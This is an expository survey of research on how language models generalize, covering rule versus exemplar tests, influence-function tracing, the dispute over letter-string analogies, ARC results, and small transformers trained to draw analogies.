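### The partial-exposure test

*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) introduced a test based on psychologists' experiments with categories. Each object has two features. The first is A or B, and the second is X or W. The learner sees labels for AX, AW and BW, and must then label BX.

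In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (2022), Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues gave language models a version with coloured shapes and invented labels.

| Combination | Object | Label |
|---|---|---|
| AX | red triangle | hib |
| AW | red square | hib |
| BW | blue square | fep |
| BX | blue triangle | ? |

Colour alone explains the three labels, but shape alone does not, because the two squares have different labels. A learner that uses the simplest sufficient rule will therefore call the blue triangle "fep". A learner that goes by overall similarity should give each label about half the time, because the blue triangle has the same shape as one "hib", the same colour as the "fep", and nothing in common with the red square.

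Random guessing would also produce an even split. Chan and colleagues ruled this out in their experiments on small networks by including a third label, with its own examples, that a guessing network would sometimes choose.

A model might also answer "fep" just because it gives more weight to colour than to shape. To measure this bias, the researchers used a control condition without the red square. Colour and shape then explain the two remaining labels equally well, so the share of "fep" answers shows how strongly the model already favours colour. Adding the red square should not affect a learner that only compares examples, since the square shares no feature with the blue triangle. But a rule-user can infer from the square that shape is irrelevant. If "fep" answers rose from 60 percent in the control to 85 percent with the red square, the 25-point rise would be the evidence of rule use.

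Dasgupta and colleagues also used a condition without AX, the red triangle. The examples then include no triangles, and both kinds of learner should call the blue triangle "fep". Adding the red triangle makes no difference to a learner that uses a rule, but it makes a learner that compares with examples more likely to answer "hib". Dasgupta and colleagues use the resulting fall in accuracy to measure exemplar bias.

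The test shows how many features a decision depends on, but not whether the model reached it by comparing examples or by applying a rule. A model that compared the new object with stored examples, but had learned to ignore shape, would give the same answers as one that applied a rule.

### What the early experiments found

Dasgupta and colleagues first tested the measure on statistical models whose strategy they knew, and it classified them correctly. They then trained a small recurrent network, an older kind of language network, to tell positive from negative film reviews. The irrelevant second feature was whether the review contained the word "film". When no training review contained the word, the network classified 84 percent of the test reviews correctly. When the researchers added training reviews that contained the word, all with the opposite sentiment to the test reviews, accuracy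 fell to 30 percent. The added reviews had correct labels and fitted the original rule, so a model using that rule should not have changed its answers.

An image network did the same with photographs of celebrities. It had to recognise men and was tested on photographs of blond men. It got 75 percent right when its training data contained no blond women and 60 percent when the data included them.

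The network may simply have learned a correlation between blond hair and being a woman. Dasgupta and colleagues argue against this because accuracy barely fell with another training set in which the two features were equally correlated. But by their own formula, any other set with the same correlation must include some examples of the tested combination. Those examples would help almost any learner, so the control is weaker than it looks.

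Chan and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on artificial objects made of two strings of numbers, so that neither feature was easier to learn. When the three combinations were part of the training data, the networks gave BX the label of B every time. When the examples appeared only in the context, the networks chose each of the two labels equally often. The networks had already learned to use examples in the context, but on tasks that either strategy could solve.

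A language model with 70 billion parameters (weights) behaved differently from the small transformers. In the control condition it preferred colour to shape. Adding the third example made it choose the predictive feature more often, whether that was colour or shape, so its use of the context was partly rule-based. This effect was smaller in a 7-billion-parameter model and almost absent in a 1-billion-parameter model.

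Chan and colleagues suggest that large models learn to apply rules because language has a rule-like structure. They showed that training can produce this behaviour by training a small transformer on sequences in which BX always had B's label. The transformer then used the rule with new examples in its context. They did not test what the language models had learned in their weights, which would have required controlling the training data and retraining the models.

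### Weights and context in later models

A checker cannot assume that models always use rules for what they learned in training and comparison with examples for what they read in the context. Later work supports neither claim as a general law, and Dasgupta and colleagues' networks leaned towards comparison even though they had learned in their weights.

In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) asked how GPT-J, an open language model, turns invented adjectives into nouns, such as "cormasive" into "cormasivity" or "cormasiveness". They fitted two simpler programs to adjectives and nouns from GPT-J's training text. One derived rules, and the other compared each new word with stored words. The two predicted GPT-J's choices equally well for adjectives with the regular endings "-able" and "-ish".

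For "-ous", where usage varies, the comparison program matched 70 percent of GPT-J's choices, and the better version of the rule program matched 66 percent. For "-ive", the figures were 69 and 66 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Given the invented word "pepulative", for example, the rule program chose "-ity", but the best-matching comparison program chose "-ness", as GPT-J did, because "manipulativeness" is common in the training text.

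GPT-J was also more confident about frequent nouns than rare ones, even for endings that almost always follow a rule. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that it does not use rules here at all. The evidence doesn't quite support that, because a model could apply a rule and also have memorized common words, and the memorization would be enough to raise its confidence.

Training can also push a model towards using rules. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) describes a method that puts the rules of addition in the model's input and trains it to recite and follow them step by step. After fine-tuning on as few as 100 sums with numbers of up to five digits, models could add numbers of up to 12 digits. The researchers supplied the rule in that experiment, and models can do surprisingly badly when they have to extract one from ordinary fine-tuning examples. *On the generalization of language models from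 in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuned models can fail even to reverse a relation they were trained on, and that models sometimes generalise better when the same information is given in context.

The evidence is mixed on whether language models compare a new case with the examples in their context or apply a rule inferred from them. In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) gave three language models up to 30 labelled texts similar to the one they had to classify. They gave the same texts to two simple classifiers, one that took a majority vote among the examples and one that used logistic regression. The language models agreed slightly more often with the vote, but only when the examples were relevant. On one set of film reviews, the vote was right about 73 percent of the time and GPT-4o-mini 92 percent, presumably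 because the model had already learned to recognise positive reviews.

Even the agreement is weak evidence of comparison, because a vote and a rule will usually give the same answer when all the retrieved examples have the same label.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) examines the models' internals and reaches a different conclusion. It studies attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one position in the text to another. Some heads find an earlier match and copy what followed it. Others produce an encoding of the task that the examples have in common. Disabling heads in 12 language models showed that performance depended mainly on the task-encoding heads, especially in larger models. This fits Chan and colleagues' finding that larger models rely more on rules. Many of the task-encoding heads had been copying heads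 earlier in training, so the two mechanisms may be stages of one development.

Loo and colleagues provide further evidence against simple comparison. In their invented-word task, language models matched people's answers at least as well as the best Bayesian models, which have built-in logical operators such as "and" and "not". Models based on similarity had previously done much worse at explaining people's answers on this task.

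### When a model switches strategy

The same network can change strategy during training. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) gave a small transformer two labelled handwritten characters, followed by another specimen of one of them. Each character kept its label throughout training, so the network could either copy the label from the matching example or memorise which label belonged to each character.

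Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the context to test whether the network was using the examples there or its memory. Early in training, it mostly gave the swapped label, so it was using the examples. After much more training, it always gave the original label. Even then it was not using memory alone, because it did little better than chance unless the correct label appeared somewhere in the context, attached to either character.

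The variety of the training data also matters. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on tasks such as predicting the next ball drawn from an urn. Suppose that training used only two urns, one with 80 percent red balls and one with 20 percent, and that a new sequence contains six red balls out of ten. A network that has memorised the urns will give the next ball about a 76 percent chance of being red, because the first urn is 16 times as likely as the second to produce that sequence. A network that relies on the sequence itself will predict about 58 percent, or (6 + 1)/(10 + 2), where the added numbers allow for the small sample.

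Transformers trained on few urns behaved like the memorising predictor, and those trained on many behaved like the counting one. Those trained on an intermediate number began by counting and later switched to memorising. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Memorising predicts the training data better but is more complex, and networks tend to learn simpler solutions first.

In *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) attributed a similar switch to how fast different parts of a small network learned. One part memorised labels, and another learned to copy them from the context. If memorising finished first, it left hardly any errors for the other part to learn from. With more than about 10,000 items to memorise, the network learned to copy instead.

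More recently, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence of two thresholds, one set by speed and the other by capacity. Below the lower threshold, the network memorises before it can learn to generalise. Between the two, it generalises for a while and then memorises. Above the upper threshold, it continues to generalise, apparently because it lacks the capacity to memorise.

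These small-network experiments show whether a model uses the examples in its context, not whether it compares examples or applies a rule. A network that copies the label of a matching character uses its context, but only by comparison.

Large models can also switch abruptly between continuing a pattern and applying a rule. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested saved versions of OLMo3, an open language model, from different points in its training. One test listed sums whose answers happened to be 1, 2 and 3, then asked for 68 − 60. The correct answer is 8, but a model that continues the pattern gives 4. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 81 percent after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0 percent after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion, while its scores on ordinary benchmarks hardly changed. Larger models were better at avoiding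 the pattern but showed the same jumps on harder tasks.

"Add one to the last answer" is also a rule that fits the examples, so this was more a switch between two criteria than a switch from rules to comparison. A checker still has reason to be cautious, because a result from one version of a model may not hold for the next, even if both do equally well on standard tests.

### Tracing an answer to training examples

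Another approach is to find which cases an answer depends on. The checker can test a case in the context by deleting it and running the model again. Testing each training case this way would mean retraining the model without it, which takes too much computation when the training set is large. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, give the basic formula:

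f(θ₋ᵢ) − f(θ) ≈ (1/N) qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here θ stands for the trained weights, θ₋ᵢ for the weights after training without example i, and N for the number of examples. f measures the behaviour of interest, such as how strongly the model prefers one answer. The gradient gᵢ measures how the error on example i changes as each weight changes, and q is the gradient of f. The Hessian H measures how sharply the average training error curves around the trained weights.

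At the end of ideal training, the pulls of all the examples on the weights cancel out. Removing example i removes its pull, gᵢ/N, and the weights move until the remaining examples balance again. Multiplying gᵢ/N by H⁻¹ gives this move, which is smaller where the error curves more steeply. Multiplying the move by q gives the resulting change in behaviour.

For example, a model with a single weight might predict the same waiting time for every benefit claim. It learns from 100 claims with an average wait of 20 days, one of which took 119 days. If the error is half the squared difference, then H = 1, q = 1 and gᵢ = 20 − 119 = −99. The formula gives an estimated change of −0.99 days in the prediction if the slow claim is removed. Retraining without that claim would lower the prediction from 20 to 19 days, a change of −1.

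The assumptions that make this example work so well don't hold for language models. Their training usually stops before the error reaches a minimum, and the error surface is not a simple bowl. Even for Dai and colleagues' small model with 67 million weights, H would have more than four quadrillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Dai and colleagues therefore interpret a score as the trained model's response to giving a sentence slightly more weight, not as a prediction of what retraining would do.

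*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) first applied the method to language models with 810 million or more parameters. It found that patterns of influence changed greatly with model size. According to Dai and colleagues' summary of its results, the influential texts in larger models tended to share fewer words with the query. This would be consistent with larger models relying less on surface resemblance.

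Tracing facts has been harder. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 study by Ruis and colleagues of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, the 500 most influential documents included ones supporting a fact in only 30 to 55 percent of cases. Chang and colleagues found, also in 2025, that ordinary keyword search was better than influence scores at finding texts that state a fact.

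### How reliable the tracing is

Dai and colleagues tested influence scores by retraining small models. For each of 15 points of English grammar, they set aside the sentences that directly illustrated it. From the rest, they removed the 60,000 most influential, about 2.5 percent of the training text. In all five models, this lowered accuracy on every point of grammar more than removing similar random sentences did, by a median of 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences chosen for a different point of grammar usually had almost no effect, so the scores had not just picked out sentences that were useful for everything.

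Direct examples never made up more than 34 percent of the 60,000 most influential sentences. For one test of whether "themselves" matched a complicated subject, the influential sentences included "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a much simpler subject. The experiment supports the scores for large groups of sentences, but not for any single sentence.

Sindlinger and colleagues ran a stricter test of whether the method finds the right examples. They trained one model on a full set of texts and another on the same texts without the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so the removed sentences must have mattered. Then they counted how many of the ten most influential sentences for each question had been removed.

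| What the model had learned | Best share of the top ten from the removed group |
|---|---|
| "There are few", not "there are all" | 86% |
| Word order in "which" questions | 51% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | 51% |
| Matching "himself" or "herself" to a noun | 30% |
| Facts, general texts | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

These shares are far better than chance, since the method searched about five million sentences. But keyword search found the right sentences every time for "himself" and "herself", where influence functions did worst among the grammatical patterns. For Wikipedia facts, 66 percent of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected, such as Paris without France. Some of those sentences may have helped the model, as Dai and colleagues' indirect examples did, so they may not all be errors.

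The figures also come from favourable conditions. The ranking compared each sentence's influence on the right answer with its influence on a wrong one, but a checker may not know which answer is right. Without that comparison, the method did not work well for "himself" and "herself" or for words like "anymore". Sindlinger and colleagues also used small models and trained each only once, although influence scores vary between training runs.

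*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on a single type of attribution method can give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim.

Even perfectly tracing a network's answers to its training examples would not show whether it compares cases or uses a rule. In Bench-Capon's original welfare data, very few refusals depended on age alone. A network that learned the age condition correctly would have learned it largely from those few claims, whether it stored them for comparison or used them to find the rule. A checker would still need to test it on new claims for which the two strategies give different answers.

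## The dispute over letter-string analogies

Tracing a model's answers to its training examples requires the training data, which AI companies seldom publish. Outsiders can instead run an out-of-distribution test, which uses kinds of cases that were not in the training examples. A model that only imitates familiar cases should fail this test, but a model can also fail for other reasons. Researchers have argued about those reasons since 2022 in the case of letter-string analogies, which are small puzzles about the alphabet.

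### The puzzle and the first result

If abcd becomes abce, what does ijkl become? Most people answer ijkm, because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet. Douglas Hofstadter proposed these letter-string analogies in 1985 as a simplified setting for studying how people make analogies. They are relational analogies, since abcd and ijkl have no letters in common. No answer is strictly correct. For example, ijke fits the rule "change the last letter to e".

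Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave such problems to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and to 57 undergraduates. The problems used six kinds of change: extending the sequence, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, replacing the first letter with the previous one, deleting a repeated letter, correcting a wrong letter, and sorting. In harder problems the target also differed in form from the source, for example by running backwards, doubling every letter (iijjkkll), or using words such as "cold cool warm" instead of letters.

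GPT-3 outscored the students, with odds of a correct answer 1.76 times theirs. If the students had got half the problems right, GPT-3 would have got about 64 percent right. Most of the lead came from the simple problems, and GPT-3 and the students tended to do worse on the same kinds of problem. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired an ability to reason by analogy "zero-shot", meaning without any training on the task.

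### Changing the alphabet

Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, objected that nobody could call the problems new to GPT-3 without knowing its training data, since several web pages discuss letter-string puzzles. They made less familiar versions with a shuffled alphabet, printed in the prompt, that began x y l k w b f z t n j r q a, and moved letters two steps along it instead of one. For example, if xylk becomes xylb, then tnjr should become tnja.

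A group of 121 undergraduates did about as well on these versions as on the originals. GPT-3 got fewer than 10 percent right on four of the six kinds of change. It continued to do well on deleting a repeated letter and on sorting, which, as Hodel and West point out, use only letters already in the string.

Researchers call such variants counterfactual tasks because they keep the problem's structure but change a familiar fact, here the order of the alphabet. A model might fail one only because it has not understood the changed fact, so researchers add comprehension checks, which are easy questions about the new setting. Hodel and West used a loose check, counting GPT-3 as able to handle a change if it kept at least 30 percent of its original accuracy. GPT-3 fell below that threshold on one kind of problem.

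Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger study with better checks. They created 28 alphabets with 2 to 20 letters rearranged, and others consisting of symbols. As a check, they asked the models which letter came just after or before a given one. GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly, and the previous letter at least 97 percent of the time.

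The table shows the percentage of correct answers across all alphabets, including the ordinary one. Each column gives the number of ways the target differed in form from the source.

| | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.4 | 35.8 | 31.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3 | 48.8 | 33.3 | 19.4 | 16.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0 | 17.5 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4 | 45.2 | 27.1 | 21.9 | 19.5 |

On the simple problems in the first column, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' scores fell sharply, especially with symbols. The hardest problems are a poor test of the effect of unfamiliar alphabets, because people and models did badly on them even with the ordinary one. Lewis and Mitchell's participants also beat Webb and colleagues' students on the original simple problems, so part of GPT-3's lead over people in 2022 may have depended on which people took the test.

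### A failure to count?

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb, Holyoak and Lu had already responded to Hodel and West and to a shorter first study by Lewis and Mitchell. They argued that a solver has to work out the positions of letters in a shuffled alphabet, and that language models were known to be bad at counting. To test this, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs.

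In one problem, qahv became qahm, and GPT-4 had to change kwbf in the same way. It wrote a program that numbered the letters of the shuffled alphabet from 0, which gave positions 12, 13, 14, 15 for qahv and 12, 13, 14, 17 for qahm. GPT-4 then moved the last letter of kwbf forward two places and correctly answered kwbt.

According to Webb and colleagues' error count, GPT-4 with code solved 40 of 60 problems with one-letter steps and 30 of 60 with two-letter steps. These scores did not differ significantly from those of about 100 people at each step size. GPT-4 without code did significantly worse. GPT-4 with code did equally well with a newly shuffled alphabet, so it was not recalling published answers.

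The critics' argument can be set out as follows.

1. A solver that works by relations will do about as well when the same relations hold in a new alphabet.
2. People did about as well, but the models did much worse.
3. The models understood the new alphabets.
4. Therefore, the models' success with the ordinary alphabet did not come from a general ability to work by relations.

The reply denies the first premise.

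1. A solver needs two abilities for the variants: working by relations, and locating letters in an unfamiliar list.
2. A failure shows only that at least one of these is missing.
3. When a tool located the letters, GPT-4 did about as well as people.
4. Therefore, GPT-4 could work by relations and failed only at locating letters, an auxiliary step.

The reply's second premise is right and applies to any out-of-distribution test. For example, a model that wrongly decides an unusual benefit claim may have the wrong criterion or may have misread a date.

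Lewis and Mitchell deny that the auxiliary step is necessary. A solver can see which letter follows b without knowing that b is the sixth letter, and GPT-4 passed the check on finding the next letter. If it names a neighbouring letter correctly 97 percent of the time, it should still solve about 86 percent of problems that take five such look-ups, far above the 45 percent it achieved on simple problems. However, the checks covered only naming the neighbour of a given letter. Nobody tested whether GPT-4 could work out how two given letters are related, which a solver must do to understand the source pair.

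The experiment with code has a weakness too, because it changed more than the model's ability to count. Webb and colleagues told the version of GPT-4 without code to give only its answer, while the version with code wrote out its reasoning at length, which might have helped even without a program. The program also turned an unfamiliar puzzle about letters into one about consecutive numbers, a very common pattern in training text. The critics could therefore accept the result and still say that GPT-4 draws analogies only in familiar material. But GPT-4 chose this translation without a hint, and a person who made a puzzle easier in this way would get credit for it.

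Code helped more with some kinds of problem than others. GPT-4 solved 37 of the 40 one-step problems that involved extending a sequence, moving a letter or deleting one. It solved only 6 of the 20 sorting problems and none of the 20 that involved correcting a wrong letter. People's scores followed a broadly similar pattern.

Many of these errors may not be failures of analogy. In one sorting problem, xklyw became xylkw, and the solver had to change hrqaj in the same way. The intended answer was jrqah, which sorts the letters by the shuffled alphabet. But the example also swaps the second and fourth letters, and doing the same to hrqaj gives haqrj. Of GPT-4's 50 errors, 23 followed a valid alternative rule, as did 39 percent of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's first study. A single example cannot show which rule the test's designers intended, so accuracy here partly measures agreement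 with them.

### What would separate the two readings

One useful experiment would give the model the look-ups in words ("after k comes w, after w comes b") and leave the letters unchanged. If the model still failed, locating letters would not be the problem. Another experiment would let the model reason in writing without running code.

Researchers could also use problems that are unfamiliar but do not depend on positions in a list. Existing results of this kind are mixed. GPT-3 could still delete a repeated letter when the alphabet was shuffled, which supports Webb and colleagues. Lewis and Mitchell also tested a task from the original 2022 study that uses grids of digits with one entry missing. But when they moved the gap from the bottom right corner to a random place, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81 to 48 percent, while people's rose from 72 to 77 percent. GPT-4 correctly located the gap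 in all nine positions, so a failure to find it does not explain the drop.

A defender could reply that GPT-4 had to answer immediately and that filling a gap in the middle of a text is harder for a model trained to continue texts. That may be true, but if every failure is blamed on an auxiliary step, no result could show that the model lacks the ability itself. The defender should have to test the auxiliary step separately and show that the model fails it. Critics who attribute a success to training data should likewise have to test that explanation.

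### The same puzzles in 2026

Newer models have produced different results. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five models Webb and colleagues' shuffled-alphabet problems, 600 at each step size.

| Model | One-letter steps | Two-letter steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
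| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

In the earlier study, people scored 51.5 percent on problems with two-letter steps. GPT-5.4 apparently did not run code, which suggests that written reasoning is enough for the look-ups. Even at low reasoning effort, it solved 89 percent of the one-step problems.

However, a model may now pass the test because it has seen the problems in training. An early version of Hodel and West's paper put the two-step problems online in 2023, and they all use the same shuffled alphabet, so GPT-5.4 may have trained on them. The other four models' uneven scores show that publication alone does not produce a near-perfect result. Researchers could easily check whether GPT-5.4's score depends on having seen the problems by testing it with a newly shuffled alphabet.

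Low scores are also hard to interpret. Qwen3.8-27B got 3 percent right when it had to correct a wrong letter in a two-step sequence, but Long and colleagues counted only exact matches with the intended answer. On the same kind of problem in 2024, all ten of GPT-4's errors followed a valid alternative rule, and Qwen's errors may have done so too.

### Abstract patterns in grids

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019, poses a similar problem with pictures. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver must make the same change to a new grid. Models usually receive the grids as rows of digits, one digit per colour.

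In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked solvers to state their rule as well as produce the grid. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler tasks built around ideas such as "inside" and "above". OpenAI's o3 produced the right grid in 76 percent of tasks, compared with 73 percent for people who saw the tasks as images. But about 27 percent of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or not the intended one, compared with about 7 percent of people's correct grids.

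In one task, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the digit representing their colour, and removed the first two. This rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. More than 90 percent of the grids the researchers examined matched the stated rule, so the stated rules are reasonable evidence of what the models did. The comparison with people is less certain, because the researchers could not classify another 19 percent of people's rules. If all of those were unintended too, people would have done only slightly better than o3.

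The models had the opposite problem when they received images instead of digits. Using code, o3 stated the intended rule in 40 percent of tasks but produced the right grid in only 29 percent. This is good evidence of an auxiliary failure, because the researchers could see that the model had found the rule and then failed to carry it out.

Beger and colleagues also replaced the digits with symbols such as "?" and "@" in tasks from the original ARC and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from about 79 to 65 percent on the original tasks and from 23 to 15 percent on ARC-AGI-2. They suspect that the model had been trained on ARC tasks and had become too reliant on the digits. As in the earlier dispute, there is another possible explanation, since a model may also read long rows of punctuation less accurately.

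A wrong rule has a fair chance of passing when a task has only one test grid. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, therefore wrote a program that generated 1,600 new tasks with ten test grids each. The best of the openly available models they tested got 63 percent of the grids right, but every model got all ten right in fewer than 24 percent of tasks. If a model had solved either all or none of the grids in each task, its two percentages would have been equal. The models must therefore often have solved only some of a task's grids, either because they had a rule that works only sometimes or because they made mistakes in applying the right one.

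### Whether the dispute survives higher scores

The strongest systems now do very well on tests of this kind. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks rose from 24 percent in 2025 to 91 percent in December 2026. A newer test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games with no instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal.

The argument about GPT-4 and its code has recurred over ARC-AGI-3. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* attributed GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to the harness, the software that connects the model to the games. With a harness that kept the model's reasoning from earlier moves and condensed long histories, the model completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

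In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that this newer model scored 62.7 percent with a harness that carried forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 percent with one that preserved its reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credited the harness. But the harness preserved only what the model had worked out for itself and added no information about the games. The case for an auxiliary failure is therefore stronger here than for GPT-4, whose program had changed the puzzle into a more familiar one.

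A success on a new problem is more informative than a failure, because the solver must get every step right to succeed but can fail through a single mistake. The 2026 results therefore show that the failures of GPT-3 and GPT-4 did not reflect a permanent limit on language models. Lewis and Mitchell had not claimed such a limit, and they left reasoning models to later work. Researchers may never learn what GPT-3 lacked, because OpenAI has withdrawn it.

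The remaining dispute is about how a model reaches its answers. Even a high score can include answers produced by the wrong rule, as o3's did. Researchers can learn more by examining a model's internals, as *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) does for letter strings in small open models, or by having the system write its rule as a program. The agents described in Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) write such programs and scored 87 percent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. A checker can read a program and run it on as many new grids as needed, though in Frieder's system a further step may revise the program's output before it becomes the final answer.

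## Small transformers trained to draw analogies

Outsiders cannot search the texts that GPT-3 learned from, which is one reason its results on letter strings have so many possible explanations. Researchers avoid this problem by inventing the training data. If a small network learns from a few hundred made-up facts, researchers know which conclusions the data left out and can watch the network's weights change as it begins to draw them. Two studies from 2026 did this with small transformers.

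The idea goes back to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton trained a network on two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian. *Learning to See Analogies* (2020) describes the task, which had 24 people and 104 facts such as "Sophia's father is Marco". The network also learned relationships that Hinton had left out of its training.

Lampinen, Hsu and McClelland (2017), in *Analogies Emerge from Learning Dynamics in Neural Networks*, studied analogy using a few letters. In their data, R can follow P or D (as in "draw"), and L can follow P or S. In the same pattern, the Greek letter ρ can follow π or δ, and λ can follow π or σ. The two alphabets share no inputs or outputs, so a network could learn them separately, but in about 75 percent of runs it learned the common pattern.

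For the letter R, a typical network computed the scores 1, 1, 0 for P, D, S and 0, 0, −1 for π, δ, σ. The Greek scores are the Latin ones minus 1, and the network's last step turns negative scores into zeros. The network therefore used the same pattern for both alphabets and suppressed the output for the wrong alphabet. This solution needs two hidden units, while learning the alphabets separately takes three. But the network could match R with either ρ or λ, because the data fit both pairings equally well.

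### Naming a counterpart

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on 20 invented entities in two groups of ten. Every ordered pair within a group has a relation drawn at random from 10,000 names, giving 90 basic facts per group. Each entity has a counterpart in the other group, and any two entities in a group have the same relation as their counterparts. For example, if entity 3 has relation 4712 to entity 8, and their counterparts are 13 and 18, then 13 has relation 4712 to 18.

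The network also learned from composed facts and pairings. A composed fact chains two relations, as when "mother of" and "father of" combine into "grandmother of". A pairing links an entity to its counterpart through a special symbol f, as in "3, f, 13". The researchers held out a tenth of the composed facts and a tenth of the pairings for testing. To complete a held-out pairing, the network has to identify the entity that plays the same role in the other group.

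The network first memorised its training facts, then learned to compose relations it had not seen together, and only later named counterparts correctly.

The default experiment is very small: it has ten pairings, and holding back a tenth of them leaves one to test in each run. Minegishi and colleagues also found the ability in larger versions, including one with 100 entities in up to five groups. It appeared less reliably when they removed the symbol f and the network had to work out from partial lists of entities that it should match them.

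The task is easier than most real analogies in one respect, because the network never has to recognise that two differently named relations are alike. With 10,000 names for 90 facts, a relation name usually occurs just once in each group, so it works almost like a label for matching facts. Lampinen and colleagues, by contrast, gave the two families in their version of Hinton's task separate inputs for relationships, as if one used "uncle" and the other "zio". They still found signs of the analogy inside every network they trained.

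### What the ability depends on

The ability to compose relations was fairly robust, but the ability to name counterparts appeared or disappeared depending on details of the data and training. One such detail is weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step.

| Setting | Effect on naming counterparts |
|---|---|
| Weight decay of 0.01 or 0.1 | appears sooner than with none |
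| Weight decay of 1 | never appears |
| 100 relation names | never appears |
| 1,000 relation names | appears in some settings, then fades |
| Width of 64 | almost never appears |
| Width of 128 or 256 | appears more often |
| Width of 512 | harder to learn than at 128 or 256 |
| 90 percent of pairings kept back | never appears |
| Many basic facts removed | never appears |

Networks of width 512, which use 512 values to represent each symbol, did badly. Deeper networks also did badly at first, but succeeded once the researchers adjusted the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. The poor result at width 512 may have a similar cause. A failure under one set of training choices is therefore weak evidence that a type of network cannot draw analogies.

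Minegishi and colleagues say the network needs many relation names because it can tell entities apart only by their relations. A rough calculation supports this. With ten entities in a group and 100 names, the name used in one fact also appears in another fact of the same group about 56 percent of the time. This falls to about 8 percent with 1,000 names and to under 1 percent with 10,000.

With 1,000 names, the network lost the ability as training continued, even though it still fit its training data. Singh and colleagues saw a similar loss when their small transformer stopped copying labels from its context.

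### Mapping by adding a vector

A transformer represents each symbol by a list of numbers called its embedding, which one can picture as a point in space. At the start of training the points lie at random. By the time the network can name counterparts, the two groups of points have roughly the same shape, and the network gets from one to the other by adding the same vector each time:

target ≈ source + f

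Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, and three entities lie at (0, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 3), with their counterparts at (4, 1), (6, 2) and (5, 4). The network can learn from the first two pairings that f is (4, 1). Adding f to (1, 3) then gives the correct counterpart, (5, 4), even though that pairing was not in the training data. This works only if training on the facts about relations has already placed the third counterpart correctly relative to the other two.

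The network does the addition with its attention head. At the position of f, the head retrieves information about the source entity, and the network adds this to its representation of f. It then outputs the entity that best matches the sum. Researchers have long known that word embeddings allow similar arithmetic, in which "woman" minus "man" is close to "queen" minus "king".

To follow the embeddings during training, Minegishi and colleagues used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

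E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the embedding of entity i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are counterparts and 0 otherwise. The energy is thus the sum of the squared distances between counterparts. In the example each squared distance is 4² + 1² = 17, so the total is 51 if we count each pair once.

Low energy shows that counterparts are close together, but not necessarily that the groups have the same shape. If the second group lay one unit to the right of the first, f would be (1, 0) and the energy would fall from 51 to 3, but the addition would work no better. The researchers therefore also checked whether the step from source to target pointed in the same direction as f. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

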